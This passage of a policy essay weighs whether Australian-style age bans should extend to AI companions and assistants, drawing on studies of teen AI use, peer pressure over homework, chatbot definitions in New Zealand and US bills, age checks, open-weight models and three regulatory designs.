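| A workable age check | Unreliable near 16 | Easier if the limit is 18 | Many products, some without accounts |
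| A liable provider | Clear | Clear for hosted apps | Clear, except for models run at home |
| An acceptable loss | Contact with friends | Comfort for some lonely children | Information, tutoring and private questions |

### Acting before habits set

Supporters of extending the restrictions to AI mainly make an argument about timing. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, writes that governments have a short period in which they can still influence a new technology's design and business model. Her essay, *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, appeared on After Babel, Jonathan Haidt's newsletter. She argues that governments missed that period with social media because by the time the harms were obvious, the apps were part of childhood and companies had a great deal to lose. AI companions also make money by holding attention, but their business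 models are still changing.

States could extend the reasoning to AI without banning it. Bernstein lists five tools that US states developed for social media and could reuse: duties of care or loyalty, limits on addictive features, risk assessments, a minimum age and parental controls. Bernstein expects a minimum age for AI companions to meet less resistance than one for social media, because companions are not yet mainstream in youth culture. Legislators could lift it later if the benefits turned out to be larger than expected.

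That expectation doesn't fit well with the Common Sense Media survey the essay cites, in which 52% of American teenagers used AI companions regularly, though the survey probably counted some use of assistants as companion use. The period Bernstein describes may still be open for apps marketed as companions, which far fewer children seem to use, but it has largely closed for assistants, which most American and Australian teenagers already use. A government that wanted to take ChatGPT away from 14-year-olds would now face much the same problem Australia faced with Instagram in 2024.

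The business models of AI and social media companies are also only partly alike. A company that sells a flat monthly subscription pays for the computing behind every extra hour of chat, and benefits only if that use keeps the customer subscribed. Advertising would make its incentives more like Instagram's. A US Senate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising on chatbots. ITIF opposes the ban, arguing that losing that revenue would leave fewer free services for poorer families.

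At the panel Burns reported on, Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said legislators should drop the most extreme proposals and watch how the products develop. He argued that no company wants to be the one whose chatbot hurt somebody. ITIF adds that the usual comparison with cigarettes fails because all cigarette brands contain the same dangerous chemicals, while chatbots differ from one another.

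But differences between products are a reason to write rules that distinguish them, not to delay the rules. Withrow is right that companies have improved their products, but Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors, and OpenAI introduced parental controls, only after families had sued. Waiting for long studies makes little sense when the products change so fast. A rule written for the chatbots of 2025 goes out of date just as quickly, though, so Bernstein's suggestion that an age limit could be temporary seems sensible. Bernstein admits that acting early may deprive children of benefits nobody knows about yet.

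### Falling behind instead of being left out

A chatbot works just as well when nobody else in the class uses it, so AI companions mostly lack the collective trap in which people stay on an app because others are there. A parent who deletes a companion app from a child's phone does not cut the child off from friends, and so has less need for a law that makes other parents do the same.

A ban on AI companions might also work better than Australia's social media ban, for the same reason. Many Australian teenagers stayed on the platforms because their friends did, and those who left tended to return. A child who loses an AI companion has no classmates to rejoin there, so a ban that reached only half of users should still keep many of that half away. Both points are inferences from how the products work, and no study has tested them.

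Teenagers can be drawn to the chatbot itself. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that were probably by or about teenagers. It found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress, and some posts described an age restriction as the loss of something that had helped the writer cope. Losing a companion on the same day as everyone else would not comfort such a teenager. Advance notice and help with leaving might help, and the study recommends both technical and emotional support for people who stop.

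The case for a law on AI companions rests more on what parents can't see. Bernstein points out that a child can talk to a chatbot entirely in private, whereas social media involves other people.

Schoolwork is different because a pupil's position depends on what others do. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* with about 2,000 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and Britain. They asked what parents would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Parents answered separately for cases where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI, and knew that one of their answers could be put into effect.

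Parents offered about $1.83 more for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers, so their offers were roughly $11, or more than 60%, higher at 80% use than at 20%. The researchers told a random half of the parents in the main experiment about the Turkish study, in which students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, but offered about as much as before. The share who preferred a world where no students could use AI rose from 44% to 57%.

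Many parents would buy a product they would prefer no child had. In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI did not make parents think it was better, which suggests that they were responding to pressure rather than learning from others' choices. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that 20% of parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI mentioned the fear of falling behind. More than 70% of all parents, however, thought AI would help their child in the short run.

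The experiment is good evidence that the peer mechanism exists for AI. But it measured parents' demand for a better subscription, and most of their teenagers had already used AI. The experiment did not test whether a pupil who gives up chatbots does worse than classmates who keep them.

That probably depends on how the school awards marks. A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months found that AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026). Suppose a pupil would get the same mark for both without AI, and let *w* be the share of the grade that comes from homework. Using AI raises the overall grade only if:

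1.18*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*) > 1

This is true when *w* is above about 53%. In a school where exams count for more than that, a pupil who gives up the chatbot should get a better grade, as long as the Chinese averages apply and the lost skills come back. But homework marks arrive every week and the exam may be months away, so giving up AI would feel like falling behind even to a pupil whose final grade improves.

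Older students describe this pressure. In South Korean interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), university students training in software engineering said they couldn't avoid AI because of grading curves and their classmates' use of it. One said, "Not using it is just stupid." Several of the programming students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) said that classmates' use of AI made their own effort feel less worthwhile. Both studies interviewed small groups of adults, so they can't show how common this pressure is. A RAND survey of more than 1,200 students from middle school to college, summarised in *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), found that 62% used AI for homework help and 67% thought that using it for schoolwork harmed critical thinking. Pressure from classmates could explain those answers, but so could ordinary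 temptation, since a tired student may take the shortcut even if nobody else does.

Schools can address this without a national age limit. A teacher who bases more of the grade on supervised work removes most of the advantage of copying for a whole class at once. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools adopt structured AI tools together, like the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish study.

### Saying what counts as a chatbot

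Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, considers a chatbot ban a worse idea than a social media ban. In *Government Has a Choice*, he first objects that such a ban is hard to define because AI no longer comes only as a separate product. Google's search engine answers questions with AI, Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant in Office, and Apple has built AI into its operating systems. A law that names consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT would leave the same models available through other companies' apps, while extending it to every use of those models would cover most of the software that children use.

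In the *Regulatory Impact Statement Reducing the risk of online harm to children*, New Zealand officials recommended extending a minimum age of 16 to "social AI companions" but not to ChatGPT, Gemini, Siri or Alexa, so that children could still use AI for education, health and creative work. In August 2026 the government introduced a bill on those lines, the New Zealand Parliament's *Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill* (2026). *Online safety legislation arrives in New Zealand* (Massey and Hemingway, 2026) explains that it covers services that use AI "solely or primarily" to simulate a social, emotional or other personal connection. The bill's prospects were uncertain because the government's two coalition partners did not support it and the opposition Labour Party wanted significant improvements.

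This definition addresses much of Geist's objection, but it is open to the same dispute as Australia's exemption for messaging apps, because Character.AI describes itself as an entertainment company. It offers more than 10 million user-made characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Some are friends or lovers, but others are for jokes and adventure stories, so the company could argue that its primary purpose is fiction.

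The US Senate has had similar trouble with the GUARD Act, the bill to keep under-18s off AI companions. In April 2026 its Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower definition, but Hinduja thinks it still fails. A chatbot can count as a companion under either half of the definition:

- It shows affection towards the user, or takes part in conversations that involve the user's emotional disclosures.
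- It has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Hinduja argues that the first half depends on what the user types, so an assistant becomes a companion when a girl mentions her bad day, and that the second half covers every assistant with a name. He is right that the first half is weak, but he overstates the problem, because both halves apply only if the chatbot simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Having a name also doesn't mean that a chatbot presents itself as a social entity. An assistant that remembers last week's argument and asks how things are now could well be covered. He proposes requiring both halves and considering design choices such as memory and simulated affection.

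Bernstein takes the opposite view and wants rules to cover any chatbot with human-like features, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Adam Raine's case supports this view, because he confided in an assistant he had first used for homework. Hinduja uses the same case to argue that product categories don't matter, and says a ban on companions would not have prevented what happened. But if the GUARD Act's definition covers ChatGPT, as Hinduja says it does, the act's ban would have applied to a 16-year-old using it. The case is a better argument against narrow bans like New Zealand's, which would have covered neither ChatGPT nor a 16-year-old.

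Hinduja separates AI from social media mainly because a chatbot user isn't talking to another person, whereas online safety rules have focused for thirty years on who is talking to a child. Without another person, there is no grooming by strangers or bullying by classmates, which are among the better reasons for a social media ban, but the product itself can still give dangerous advice. The distinction is also becoming less clear. ChatGPT has added group chats for up to 20 people, which led Denver's public schools to block it over worries about cyberbullying and cheating. A chatbot with group chats starts to meet the Australian condition that users interact with one another, although social interaction would also have to become a significant purpose of the service.

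*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) identifies another gap. More than 20 US states require age checks on sites where a substantial share of the content, usually a third, is pornographic. A chatbot generates each reply when a user writes to it, so regulators can't screen its content in advance or calculate what share is pornographic. This is a serious problem for rules based on the share of harmful content, but an age ban doesn't require classifying content, and regulators can still test a chatbot's replies directly.

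### Age checks without accounts, and models without a provider

Age checks could work better for romantic AI companions than for social media, because the British limit for these companions is 18. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for Yoti's face scans of 13- to 17-year-olds, which measures how often the software places them under 25. That figure is useful for a limit of 18 with a large buffer, but it is weak evidence of how well the software can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. With that buffer, people aged 18 to 24 would often need another form of proof.

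AI assistants are harder to restrict by age, mainly because people can reach them in so many ways. Geist warns that as companies add AI to their products, age checks would spread to an open-ended set of services, until much of ordinary internet use required proof of age. Hinduja and ITIF would avoid this by having the phone or computer send an age signal, so that a family sets the age only once. ITIF proposes an optional "child flag" that a parent switches on. Hinduja wants the device signal to be the default and would stop companies from collecting identity documents when it is available. His version would protect more children, including those whose parents never look at the settings, but both versions depend on somebody entering the right birthdate.

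The Australian duty applies to accounts, and a child doesn't need one to read an AI answer above a list of search results. A similar rule for assistants would push under-16s towards versions that work without logging in. Those versions might be safer in one way, because a logged-out chatbot usually can't remember earlier sessions, and memory is one of the features that New York and California restrict. But the child would lose parental controls and any alert to a parent. Nobody has tried such a rule for assistants, so how much this would matter is a guess.

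A chatbot could estimate age from the conversation, since children often mention their teachers and homework, but this means analysing users' private messages. Geist compares what people type into a chatbot to search queries and private messages, and warns that requiring companies to monitor it would lead to corporate surveillance. He argues that companies should be responsible for what their chatbots produce, which is an ordinary question of product safety.

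It is easier to identify a responsible company with AI chatbots than with social media. When a classmate bullies a girl on Instagram, Meta can blame the classmate, but when a chatbot encourages self-harm, there is no other user to blame. If an app uses another company's model, though, a law has to say which of the two must act. New Zealand's bill puts the duty on whoever manages or controls the service's operations in the country, and lets the regulator name an operator if that is unclear.

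An **open-weight model**, which anyone can download and run, has no such operator once it is on a home computer. It needs no account, no company sees the conversation, and a regulator has nobody to fine. Geist, Hinduja and the NYU researchers all warn that restrictions would push some teenagers towards such models or towards foreign services with no safety staff. The best evidence for this comes from age checks on pornography sites. When Louisiana and other states required them, some users turned to VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the law. After Britain's checks began, sites that did not comply also gained many British visitors.

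Switching to another pornography site takes seconds, though, while installing a model takes some skill and a reasonably good computer. Few Australian children who kept their accounts used even a VPN. So probably few would run a model at home at first, but they may include some of the most determined and distressed children. Apps that do the installation would make it much easier. App stores could remove such apps from phones, but teenagers can install software from any source on an ordinary laptop.

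A more immediate problem is that companies may not enforce their own limits well. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's enforcement as weak because users can easily sign up with a false age, and reports that young people still share their characters on TikTok. The evidence that under-18s still get in is anecdotal, but it resembles what happened in Australia, where entering a false birthdate was often enough to get in.

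### What a child would lose

Australian children who lose Instagram can still message their friends. Geist argues that they would lose more without AI, because it helps with learning and accessibility and answers questions about medical conditions or identity that a teenager may not want to ask an adult. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told the panel in Burns's report that children kept away from chatbots would not learn to use what he expects to be the research tool of the future.

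The educational part of that claim is weaker than it looks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a proctored experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. In the Chinese study, which followed younger pupils for far longer, everyday use lowered exam scores. The average 14-year-old might therefore learn more without unsupervised access, but one who used AI as a tutor would lose something useful. Schools could keep most of the benefit by offering a supervised version, which an age ban could exempt.

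The loss of private advice is harder to replace, especially for teenagers who have hostile parents or nobody to confide in.

According to the notes to New Zealand's bill, the risk companion apps pose to children outweighs any potential benefit. Nobody has measured the benefit to children well enough to say that with confidence, and some lonely users report relief. But a limit on these apps would leave AI assistants available, so children would lose much less than under a proposal like Manitoba's, which would cover all chatbots.

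Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects even to rules against emotional replies, comparing such rules to telling children that "they could only watch documentaries, not action movies". The comparison works better for stories and role-play, because a film is the same for every viewer, while a chatbot can respond to a particular boy's loneliness by telling him it will miss him.

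### The same cases under three designs

Legislators mostly choose between keeping children off a product, changing it for them, or making it safer for everybody. In the comparison below, the access ban sets a minimum age of 16 for companion apps, as in New Zealand's bill. The feature restrictions, like California's, switch off memory and romance for under-18s and limit their time. The safety duties require companies to test long conversations and to refer users who talk about suicide to crisis services, whatever their age.

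| Case | Companion ban under 16 | Feature restrictions under 18 | Safety duties for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-year-old in a romance with a character | Loses the account, if the check works | Keeps the app without the romance | Keeps the romance, with a safer response in a crisis |
| 16-year-old who begins to confide in a homework assistant | No effect | Shorter sessions and no lasting memory | Safer long conversations |
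| 15-year-old who copies homework | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| 15-year-old who asks an assistant about depression | No effect | Keeps a less personal assistant | Keeps the assistant, with referrals |
| Teenager running a model at home | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Adult who depends on a companion | At most an age check | At most an age check | Some protection |

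Extending the ban to every chatbot would cover the 16-year-old only if the age limit were above 16. It would stop the copying, at least on services that check ages, but it would also take the assistant away from the 15-year-old with depression.

None of the designs does much about homework, the risk that affects the most children. The companion ban gives the clearest protection in the first case but depends entirely on the age check. Feature restrictions also depend on knowing who is a child, unless the company gives everyone the restricted version. Safety duties need no age check, but they still allow a 14-year-old to have a relationship with an AI companion that the company designed to be hard to leave.

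ITIF opposes several feature restrictions. It argues that children can get around time limits with a second account, that "sycophancy" is too vague to regulate, and that users prefer flattering chatbots. It wants parents to decide, with better controls. ITIF is right about second accounts, and the same problem would apply to a ban. The preference for flattery is a poor defence, because the experiments that found it also found that flattery made people less willing to make amends. Parental controls mainly help children whose parents know about the chatbot.

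The NYU researchers are more worried that a restricted version would seem inferior and drive minors to less regulated services. That could happen, but a teenager who still has a useful chatbot presumably has less reason to look elsewhere than one without. Geist, who rejects the ban, thinks age-specific versions are more feasible for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot responds to what a user asks instead of pushing a feed. He would require companies to build these versions and have the results audited.

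ITIF warns that a broad duty to prevent harm would lead cautious companies to block useful information about mental health or sexuality. NYU researchers say risk-based rules remain underspecified and may be hard to enforce. Specific duties avoid much of this because a regulator can check, for example, whether a chatbot gives a crisis referral after 300 messages as well as after three.

Governments have mostly combined bans with safety rules, as Britain plans to do. Canada's Bill C-34 would ban under-16s from social media but set safety rules for chatbots (Stan 2026, *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*). Of the roughly 100 US state chatbot bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked this year, few would ban minors outright.

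### Lessons for adults

Nobody in this debate proposes keeping adults off chatbots, but some researchers think adults face the same pressures. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Parental Peer Pressure to Adopt AI May Harm Students* (2025) describes a "global rat race" among firms, countries and institutions, in which companies afraid of falling behind could invest in AI even when it loses them money.

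The experiments behind that claim involved parents, so it remains a conjecture about firms. A pupil who uses AI to do homework mainly gains a better place in the class, which another pupil loses, whereas a company that uses AI to make something more cheaply also benefits its customers, and a collective ban would remove that benefit. The parallel is closer where only rank matters. If all job applicants polish their letters with AI, they may be no better off than before, yet none can stop without risking a disadvantage.

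Some evidence suggests that comparison with others affects adults' use of AI. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, surveyed 396 Chinese users of generative AI and found that people who compared themselves more with others reported more problematic use, partly through fear of missing out. The survey can't establish which came first, and relying heavily on AI may also make people more anxious about what others can do with it.

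Unlike teenagers on Instagram, adults at work have an employer who can set a rule for everyone at once. A software company that wants its trainees to learn to program could require all of them to do some work without AI, so that nobody falls behind by complying. Countries have no such authority above them. A country that restricts AI on its own is in roughly the position of a student who quits TikTok while classmates stay on it, and the Australian figures suggest that a small group who quit early may not stay off. But governments are few, and unlike a class of 14-year-olds, they can sign agreements and inspect one another's compliance. The Australian experience provides very little evidence about whether such an agreement would last.
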